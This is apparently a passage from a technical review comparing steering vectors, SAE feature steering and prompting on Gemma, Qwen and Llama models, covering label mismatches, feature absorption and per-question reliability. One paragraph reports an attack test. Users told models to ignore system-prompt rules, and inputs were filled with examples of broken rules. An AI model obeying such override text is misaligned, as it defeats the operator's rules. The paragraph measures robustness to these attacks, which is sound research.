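Δ = (β/|yᶜ|)·log p(yᶜ) − (1/|y|)·log p(y)

Here |yᶜ| and |y| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, and p is the steered model's probability for each. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a low probability. A second term removes the part of each activation that points along the vector and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer.

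An earlier preference method, BiPO, measured both probabilities relative to those of the original model. Wu and colleagues suspect that this weakens steering, because the original model would almost never write the requested text, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. BiPO vectors scored only 0.173 and 0.217 at layer 20. The next table compares RePS vectors with prompts and with vectors trained only to predict the concept answers.

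| Model and layer | Prompt | Trained to predict answers | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beats the prompt in one case out of six, on the smallest model. The tests on Gemma 3 used only 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for Gemma 2. Across repeats of two training runs with different random seeds, the best scores varied by up to 0.05. The gains from RePS on the two largest models are smaller than that and may be noise. Still, the RePS score of 0.892 at layer 20 of the 9B model is nearly three times the score for a difference in means, and both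 methods produce one fixed vector that takes the same compute to add.

These vectors all require training examples for each new concept. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had tried to avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma-2-2B to read a label and output a vector. On concepts that the copy had never seen, its vectors scored 0.415 on the 2B model and 0.466 on the 9B model. They also found that a simple linear map could convert vectors from one model for use in the other, so a vector is not entirely tied to the model it came from, at least within one family. Vectors trained on the 2B model and converted for the 9B model scored 0.541, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained directly on the 9B model.

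*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) generates steering vectors from written descriptions. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs parameters for another network, on about 16,000 concept descriptions. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model with some later layers removed. In the simplest version, it takes only the description as input and produces one vector per concept. For unseen concepts on Gemma-2-9B, these vectors scored 0.633, about the same as ReFT-r1 vectors trained on 144 examples each, while prompting scored 1.091. On the 2B model, the generated vectors scored lower, at 0.373.

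The best version of HyperSteer scored 1.091 on concepts from its training set, slightly above the prompt's 1.075, and 0.934 on unseen ones. This version also takes the steered model's activations for the user's request as input and makes a new vector each time. The description therefore goes through a second large network for every request, which a fixed handle would avoid. The unseen concepts came from the same set of Gemma Scope labels as the training concepts. Sun and colleagues recommend testing on harder concepts, and their results don't show that the method could turn a detailed written definition into a vector.

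### Were the SAE features set up to fail?

Errors in the labels hurt SAEs more than any other method. If a label is wrong, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt and training examples for the concept it names, and the judge looks for that concept too, but the label doesn't change what the SAE feature produces. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns, and that this explains at least part of the low score. They also tried choosing features from examples, which did not solve the problem, but they selected features for how well they *detected* a concept, which may be the wrong test of how well they produce it.

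Jørgensen and Hansen's second objection is that AxBench applied a single steering strength to all features. The AxBench paper, however, reports using the best strength for each method on each concept. A weaker objection remains, because AxBench chose each strength from only five answers and could easily have picked a poor one by chance.

The judge could also be at fault. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that received 0 for the concept even though they plainly contained it or something close to it. When they steered with a feature for cavalry and asked for a clearer version of "The chicken is ready to eat", the model wrote about a horse that was ready to eat. A feature for Spain produced a code comment in Spanish. The effect on the benchmark is probably smaller than these examples suggest. Of the four failures they print, three also received 0 for fluency or for the instruction, so a correct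 concept rating would have raised the overall score only for the cavalry answer. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scales, but there was no clear evidence of bias for or against any method.

The judge can also score answers too highly. With a dinosaur feature switched on, Gemma suggested dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. The judge gave the answer the maximum score for following the instruction.

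Adding the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature doesn't explain the low scores either. When Wu and colleagues tried clamping, the average score over the four layers fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the objection about labels by replacing the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions and tag them by topic. A post on the sports forum might carry the tags "baseball" and "mlb". For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and used that share to predict the post's tags. If a feature predicted a tag well, they used the tag as the feature's label.

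The scoring rule for these matches strongly favours features that are active on one topic only. It modifies F1, a common measure that combines precision (how many of the posts a feature picks out have the tag) and recall (how many of the posts with the tag it picks out):

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts the feature correctly picks out, FP the number it wrongly picks out, and FN the number it misses. Ordinary F1 has w = 1. Under their settings, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts.

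In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 have the tag "baseball". Feature A picks out 80 of them and 50 other posts. Its ordinary F1 is 160 / (160 + 50 + 20), or 0.70, but its modified score is only 0.23. Feature B picks out 50 of the baseball posts and no others, and scores 0.67 on both measures. Selecting by the modified score instead of ordinary F1 therefore changes the choice from A to B. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the modified score suits the data because people often mention a topic in a post without tagging it.

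They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, removed features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B at 20 different strengths, with 20 instructions per strength. They repeatedly split the 20 answers into four parts, using three to choose a strength and the fourth to score it. Each choice used 15 answers, compared with five in AxBench.

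On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it got 0.602 and 0.580 on the 9B model. Their score was roughly three times AxBench's SAE score at layer 20, and the improvement also appeared at a layer not used to develop the method. Prompts still did better overall, but the features produced the concepts on their labels and nearly matched prompts on the concept rating. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from fluency and from following the instruction.

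They also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels and got results close to AxBench's. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from the choice of features and labels, not from how they clamped features or set the strength. Part of the improvement came from the features themselves, since those their method selected steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia labels. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, although other researchers have found that selecting features by output effect matters more.

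The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA's scores come from AxBench's 500 concepts, while the features had simpler targets, such as baseball. Prompting did better on these simpler targets, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on them. AxBench also tests how well an arbitrary labelled feature works, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the best matches on each forum. Their result suggests that SAEs contain effective features, but it is less useful to someone with a particular concept in mind, which may not be among the 50. The requirement for at least 50 posts also favours popular topics, for which SAEs are more likely to learn features.

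The method has not yet worked on a second model family. Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs and could not steer the model well.

### Is prompting an unfair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompts can seem unfair, because developers train models like Gemma to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to a vector in layer 20.

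This comparison seems fair for someone who only wants a model to use a concept, because the model has already had instruction training and a prompt can use it without further training. Steering relies on that training too, since the steered model still has to follow the user's instruction. The other methods also had advantages over the prompt. ReFT-r1 and the difference in means used 72 concept answers for each concept, and every steering method was scored at the best of 14 strengths, while GPT-4o-mini's prompt was not tuned.

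The results support the premise that prompting benefits from instruction training. Prompting's lead over the best fixed vectors is small or absent on Gemma-2-2B and larger on the bigger models, which follow instructions better. AxBench includes only instruction-tuned models, so a cleaner test would use models without instruction training and compare vectors with prompts made of worked examples. If the premise is right, it is a reason to expect prompts to stay ahead as models improve, although some later vectors trained to copy a prompt's effect have beaten the prompt baseline.

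The argument also doesn't explain why SAE features did worse than the difference in means and ReFT-r1, neither of which uses a prompt. It is more persuasive when the aim is to find out whether a feature has the effect that its label suggests, because the relevant comparison is then with the unsteered model rather than with a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves see the main value of feature steering in research of this kind. They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production.

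Because models obey text, later text can override a prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this by using either a prompt or a RePS vector with a negative strength to make models *avoid* a concept. Under ordinary conditions the prompt worked better, scoring 1.297 on Gemma-3-12B against 1.035 for the vector. They then took 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts and had the user tell the model to ignore them. The vector scored 0.870, while the prompt scored 0.427 when it came before the user's message and 0.171 when it came after. On the 27B model, the prompt scored 0.275 and 0.135 in those positions, against 0.734 for the vector. In a second attack, which filled the input with examples of broken rules, a prompt placed after the user's message worked about as well as the vector.

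## The AI self-disclaimer feature: when a label does not predict the effect

Anthropic's bias tests and AxBench both found features whose effects did not match their labels. A label summarises the texts that activate a feature most, so it is evidence only about what the feature detects. Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature at one strength and seeing whether the output fits.

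The passages that activate the feature are evidence only of what it detects. The encoder computes the feature's activation from the output of earlier layers. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, and the effect depends on how later layers process it. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, and this objective doesn't depend on the text the model goes on to write. Steering with a feature that is active on a concept may therefore produce that concept, something related to it, or nothing recognisable.

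Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that a check at a single strength can also mislead. Their "steering grid" compares the effects of steering with a feature at several positive and negative strengths with the effects of steering several features at once and of adding random vectors of the same size.

### One feature at five strengths

Small chat models tend to use a narrow vocabulary when people ask them about themselves. To study this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the open model Qwen3-1.7B 20 personal questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical tasks, such as writing a recipe. They collected 100 answers to each. About 82% of the answers to the personal questions contained at least one of eight nouns such as "consciousness" and "reality", compared with 0.3% of the practical answers. They then ranked the SAE's 32,000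 features by how much more active they were on these philosophical answers than on the others, and labelled the top features based on the answers that activated them most.

One feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top answers often began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". To test the label, the researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each at five steering strengths. In this study, the strength multiplies a vector of length 1. Activations at the steered layer had an average length of about 1,600 in the prompt and 840 in the answer, so a strength of 500 is large.

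| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Word variety, relative to unsteered | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Answers flagged by the standard repetition check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Word variety is the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words. An answer counts as intact if this ratio is at least 0.60 and no sequence of five words occurs twice.

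Turning the feature up produced fewer disclaimers, the opposite of what its label suggests. At +500, when asked whether it was sentient, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection" and then discussed the nature of thought. Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. But only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others began repeating their own phrases. The 0% disclaimer rate at +1000 is much weaker evidence about what the feature means, because the text was no longer coherent. At −500 the label predicted the effect fairly well, since disclaimers became less common and most answers stayed intact.

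A better label might have predicted the contemplative voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Claude Opus 4.7 to describe the four answers that activated the feature most, without saying whether they came from a steered model. In two separate runs, Opus described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. It mentioned disclaimers in neither run, although half of the answers opened with one. Its descriptions are fairly close to what the feature produced at +500, so part of the mismatch comes from the original label. The labels were also based only on the study's own collection of answers. Labellers usually work from a much broader range of text, which might have revealed the contemplative use.

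The result is cleaner on Gemma-2-2B, where a feature had a similar label that combined "AI self-disclaimer" with comparison with humans. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen collected 36 answers to three personal questions at each steering strength. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share in which the model spoke as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety was 0.98 of normal, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. Most answers therefore had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, although the paper describes the voice as replacing the disclaimer. A reader could have predicted from the label that suppressing the feature would reduce disclaimers, but not that the model would start speaking as "we".

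Two other Qwen features help to distinguish a change of voice from ordinary steering and from breakdown. One, with a label about humans creating art, showed roughly ordinary steering. The share of answers with philosophical nouns rose from 0% at −1000 to 50.0% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then slipped to 91.7% at +1000. The other, labelled "metaphysical questions", caused breakdown at high strength. The share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1000 because 88.9% of the answers at +1000 were repeated words or gibberish, not because the feature's meaning had changed.

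Some features in the study had the effects their labels suggest. On Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities raised the share of answers to practical tasks that used such vocabulary from zero to 50–80%, and 83.3% of those answers stayed intact.

### Broken text that passes the usual checks

The standard repetition check flagged none of the self-disclaimer answers at +500, although only one in eight was intact. It flags answers that have fewer than 20 characters, repeat one word at least six times in a row, or contain at least 21 identical characters in a row, so it misses answers that keep returning to the same few phrases. AxBench is less prone to this problem because a judge model rates the fluency of each answer.

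Another common check averages −log p over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability that the unsteered model gives each token, so less predictable text scores higher. This check favoured the wrong answers, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. The self-disclaimer feature at +500 scored 6.8 times the normal value. Another feature at the same strength made the model write single words separated by commas, and it scored only 1.3 times the normal value.

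Both checks were part of a screen that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran on all 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using 12,000 generated answers. They decided beforehand that a feature would count as switching to a different effect if, at some strength, its typical vocabulary fell at least 30 percentage points below its peak, the repetition check flagged fewer than 10% of answers, and surprise stayed under twice the normal level. Only the feature with the comma-separated words met the rule, and they rejected it on inspection. They then looked at the ten cases where the vocabulary had shifted most among answers that passed a stricter repetition check. Both reviews of each case concluded that the text was broken.

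The screen found no further case, but that doesn't show that such switches are rare. Its rule would also have missed the self-disclaimer feature, because the feature's typical vocabulary rose at +500 and its surprise was far over the limit. Qwen's text also lost variety at the strengths needed to change its voice, so there was little coherent text in which a second meaning could appear. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how often labels are incomplete, and they have not run the screen on Gemma or Llama, which tolerated steering better.

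### Suppressing three features together

Templeton and colleagues suspected that a concept ordinarily activates several related features. If so, a model might compensate when one is missing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this on Qwen by suppressing the self-disclaimer feature together with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. They added the three unit-length decoder directions and applied the sum at −500.

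The three directions are nearly at right angles, with cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110 between the pairs. The length of their sum is therefore

√(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91

and a strength of −500 gives a push of about 955. A fair comparison needs a single vector of about the same size, so they also tried 50 random directions at −1000. Both interventions made activations about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees.

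With the three features suppressed, the model sometimes wrote recipes or repair instructions that had normal headings but invented codes in place of content. A tomato soup recipe listed its level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". An automatic search for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers (9.7%, 95% confidence interval 4.8–18.7%). It flagged 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions (0.25%, interval 0.11–0.54%), and three of those six contained ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400.

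To test whether removing any three features that carry content would have the same effect, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed five other sets of three, chosen to be active on practical tasks and to give a push of the same size. None of the 360 answers contained the codes, but the repetition check flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of the answers from these sets, compared with 4.2% for the original three. The evidence suggests that suppressing the original three causes a particular kind of damage, but it rests on seven answers to three prompts.

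The researchers interpret the result as showing that the model can use the other features to compensate for one missing feature, but cannot compensate when all three are missing. The comparison with a single feature is less decisive. Suppressing only the philosophy feature with a push of the same size produced codes in 1 of 90 answers, and the confidence interval slightly overlaps the one for all three features together. On Llama, the repetition check flagged 20.8% of practical answers when three features were suppressed and 12.5% when one was suppressed with a push of the same size, and these intervals also overlap. With pushes of that size in random directions, it flagged 0%. Feature directions did more damage than random ones on all three models, but the extra effect of combining features may be partly due to the size of the push.

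### Selecting features by their effect

When a feature's label doesn't predict its effect, one can measure the effect before choosing the feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose a test that takes one run of the model per feature. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This gives a list L of the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output.

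The input score measures whether the feature is active on the tokens in its list. They take between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly, collect the most active token from each into a set T, and calculate

S_in = |{t in T that are also in L}| / |T|

The output score measures whether switching the feature on makes the model write those tokens. They give the model the words "In my experience," and find the token in L that it ranks highest as the next word. With r as that token's rank, p as its probability and |V| as the size of the vocabulary,

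P = (1 − r/|V|)·p

S_out = P(with the feature switched on) − P(without it)

The vocabulary is very large, so for a highly ranked token the first factor is close to 1 and S_out is roughly the rise in its probability.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strengths, and at high strengths the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

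Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and these often produced a word that goes with the words listed for the feature. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

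The paper tests whether selecting features by output score improves steering. Keeping only the AxBench features for Gemma-2-9B that scored at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper describes the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for the same features, 0.191 and 0.140. Relative to the paper's own unfiltered run, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Prompts had scored higher, at 1.075 and 1.072.

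The filter also removes concepts from the test, whereas AxBench scores prompts and trained vectors on all 500. The same limitation applies to Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the output score with a much lower threshold when they relabelled features from Stack Exchange tags. The score also seems best suited to concepts with characteristic words, such as hair. A feature for a teaching technique such as Socratic questioning may not make any particular next word more likely.

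### Whether SAEs with clearer features steer better

An SAE whose features are easy to describe might still provide better features for steering overall. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure each SAE's interpretability, they had a judge model describe a feature from examples, then use that description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench's method on 100 features per SAE.

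Kendall's τ between the SAEs' rankings for interpretability and steering was 0.298. This statistic is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair, −1 if it does so in none, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear relationship among the least sparse.

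Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. For the version that worked best, confidence is

C = −log(probability of the most likely token)

and a feature's score is the change in C when it is switched on. If the most likely token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, C falls from 0.69 to 0.11, a change of about −0.59. Large changes in either direction count. The measure ignores which token becomes more likely, so it doesn't use the label at all.

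| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over output scores. This figure matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection, but the scores in the table rise by 41%, 37% and 13%. The scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

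After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So an SAE's interpretability score did not predict how well its best steering features worked. The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly test whether a clearly labelled feature steers better than a vaguely labelled one in the same SAE. It does suggest that someone choosing an SAE for steering should test its steering directly.

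### Features that cover only part of a concept

A label can be wrong even about what a feature detects. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept with a clear right answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts asking for the first letter of a token and trained linear probes to read the letter from the model's activations. Then they looked for SAE features that also detected the first letter.

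Some letters were divided between features. One SAE had a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L", but none for both. This is feature splitting, the same process that turned one "San Francisco" feature into eleven in the larger Claude dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature splitting into features for commas, periods and question marks. Splitting is fairly easy to detect by training a probe that can use only one feature, then allowing it a second and checking whether it becomes clearly better at recognising the concept.

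Feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. In another SAE, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "S" was active on most of them but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This feature was about five times as active as the general one usually was, which made up for the small component. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component.

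The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to leave a feature inactive on some inputs that match its label. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the meaning of "short" by a direction w, so that the activation for the word is s + w. An SAE with separate features for s and w needs both to rebuild the activation. An SAE with features for s and s + w needs only the combined feature. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the first SAE incurs the penalty λ twice and the second incurs it once. The second SAE gets this lower penalty only if its encoder keeps the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short".

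Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the general direction into the specific feature, and the general feature stopped activating wherever the specific one was active. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) complicates the explanation by reporting 200 training runs in which no features merged in this way, although none of the runs recovered the full set of true features either. Actual training may not reach the solution that minimises the penalty, and it can fail in other ways.

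Absorption probably matters more for removing a concept than for adding it. In the toy model, the general feature's decoder direction was still correct, so adding it to an activation would still introduce the general concept. But clamping the general feature to zero would do nothing on "short", because it is already inactive there and the "short" feature carries the concept instead. Steering with the "short" feature would also push towards words starting with "S", an effect not included in its label.

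A user whose concept has split across several features could try steering with all of them. The attempt with eight Eiffel Tower features gained little, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding features can worsen the results. The study ranked features by how relevant they seemed to a task and steered with the top k together. The success rate did not rise steadily with k under any of the ranking methods, apparently because features further down the list had little effect or worked against the goal. Keeping the top half of a set and drawing the rest at random from features ranked nearby sometimes worked better than using the top k. A user would therefore have to test combinations by their output, and may have to start again if the SAE is retrained and some of the features do not reappear.

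## One steering vector tried across many prompts

A person who uses a steering vector in place of a definition needs it to work on whatever question comes next, but a vector may score well on a benchmark even if it helps on seven questions out of ten and does harm on the other three. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that they were the first to measure the effect of steering example by example. The two models they tested, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, are long out of date, but later work still uses the paper's datasets and measure.

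### The effect on each question

Tan and colleagues worked with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as an interest in music or a preference for small immediate rewards. In one question from the rewards set, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 after a week. To build a vector, they ran each training question through the model twice, once with each option filled in as the answer, and averaged the differences between the two activations at the answer token. The vector is therefore a difference in means, computed from pairs of texts that differ only in the answer.

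They measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The model's propensity for a behaviour on one question is

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Each increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of the first answer over the other by about 2.7. The steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If m is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5.

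The steerability of a whole set is the average slope of its questions, so very different sets can have the same steerability. An average of 1 could mean that every question has a slope of 1, or that half have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1. The second pattern was common among the less steerable behaviours. The slopes for the rewards questions fell into two clusters, and in several of the 40 sets the vector steered the model away from the behaviour on almost half of the questions.

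Answer format explains part of the variation between questions. Vectors often worked better when the answer that showed the behaviour was "Yes" or had a particular letter, even though the training examples contained each arrangement equally often. The favoured letter differed between datasets. Format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

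The team then changed the prompts by putting an instruction such as "You are very interested in music", or its opposite, in the system prompt or before the question. They steered with a vector built under different instructions. Vectors that worked in the original setting mostly still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.891 between the original and changed settings on Llama and 0.694 on Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average, especially on Qwen. These correlations compare whole behaviours, so a user can't infer from them whether steering will still have the intended effect on a particular question.

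Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback when using a vector as a stand-in for a definition, because people usually want one for behaviour that the model doesn't show by itself.

### Training examples that disagree

To find the cause of the failures, Braun studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. The training prompt was one possible cause, since a question with only an answer filled in may not evoke the behaviour strongly. Braun therefore compared seven kinds of prompt, each combining up to three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

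All seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that raised the propensity for the target behaviour on average, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the kind of prompt, the vectors lowered the propensity on 29% to 43% of the questions. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

Vectors built from the same dataset but with different kinds of prompt were far from identical. The project's shorter paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 for such vectors. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. So when one vector shifts the model's answer to a question the wrong way, another vector for the same behaviour may shift it the right way.

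Braun found a better predictor in the training activations. Suppose that a model has two-number activations, and that three questions about music give these differences between the musical answer and the other one:

(5, 0), (4, 3) and (4, −3)

Each has length 5, and they point roughly the same way. Their average is (4.33, 0), which is nearly as long as the differences themselves and close to all three in direction. Now suppose that another behaviour gives

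(5, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, −4)

These also have length 5, but the last two cancel and the average is only (1.67, 0). Adding it moves the first question 1.67 units in the direction of its own difference, the second question 1 unit in the direction of its own, and the third question 1 unit backwards. Tripling the strength makes the backward step three times as long, so no positive strength can fix the third question.

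Directional agreement, Braun's term for the average cosine between the differences and their mean, is 0.87 for the first behaviour and 0.33 for the second. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. The individual differences were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, where more cancelled out in the average. The spread of the lengths was otherwise similar, which suggests that inconsistent directions are the main problem.

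A second predictor uses the position of each activation along the line through the two averages:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The plus and minus signs stand for activations with and without the behaviour. If the two groups have means of 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and many activations without the behaviour lie among those with it. Steering was less reliable when d′ was low.

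Both measures are cheap, because one can compute them from the training activations before steering anything. But they only correlate with success, on one model. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, and the resulting vectors steered no better. High agreement may therefore be a symptom of a behaviour that the model represents simply, and not something that a user can produce by tidying up the examples. (All the test questions had the plain format, which could have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.)

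### How much searching a concept needs

Braun used the same layer throughout and the same strength for most tests. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* ("rank-1" means steering with one vector), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a good vector can fail such tests because the layer or strength is wrong for it. They think a useful vector usually exists, and that the difficulty is how much searching it takes to find the right layer and strength.

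Each of their 20 concepts starts from a written definition, which makes them closer to this report's subject than multiple-choice attitudes are. "Culinary-centric", for example, means describing workflows as recipes, treating data as ingredients and referring to kitchen techniques whatever the topic. GPT-5 turned each definition into five pairs of contrasting prompts, which the team combined with 100 questions to get 500 activation differences per layer. They then tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength, choosing from every layer and nine strengths, and scored each combination from 0 to 100 with help from a judge model.

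Many neighbouring settings worked well for some concepts, but for others a small change of layer or strength ruined the result. To shorten the search, Robertson and colleagues measured how well the differences agreed at the last token of the prompt and searched only the 15 layers with the best agreement. On three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, this cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The final score barely changed on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

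They also wanted to predict which concepts would stay expensive. Their measure, granularity, is

G = (agreement between prompt pairs on the same question) / (agreement over all pairs of differences)

Suppose the activation differences from different wordings of a prompt have an average cosine of 0.8 when the question stays the same, but 0.4 across all wordings and questions. Then G is 2. The wordings give similar directions for any one question, but the concept's effect on the activations changes with the question. A single vector is then a compromise, as in the second toy behaviour above. Better prompts can remove variation due to wording, but they can't do much about variation due to the question.

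Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores on Gemma 3 27B (correlation −0.46) and needed more trials on Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.37). The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. A correlation of 0.37 across 20 independent concepts would not be significant, and the reported p-value of 0.003 is consistent with about 60 data points. The analysis may therefore have counted repeated searches on the same concept as separate data points.

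The difficulty of finding good settings probably doesn't explain the earlier failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search for the behaviours that steered worst, almost all had the same best layer as before. A good score for a setting is also a poor guide to how many individual questions went wrong. Many concepts have a decent vector that a careless search would miss, but even a decent vector can fail on a sizeable minority of inputs.

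### Which activations go into the vector

Anyone building a steering vector also has to decide where in a text to record the activations. For a vector that produces answers full of emoji, the activations could come from an instruction to use emoji, an answer that contains some, or both together. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared these sources using the same steering method. The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets, including cats, coffee, happiness and emoji. A steered answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it both on target and readable.

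The table gives success rates averaged over the three models and the four families into which the targets fall.

| Text used to build the vector | Last token only | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Vectors taken from answers that visibly contain the concept performed worst. Ye and colleagues think the best signal comes at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the instruction but not yet begun to follow it. By the end of an answer, the emoji have already been written, and the activation may record only that they occurred.

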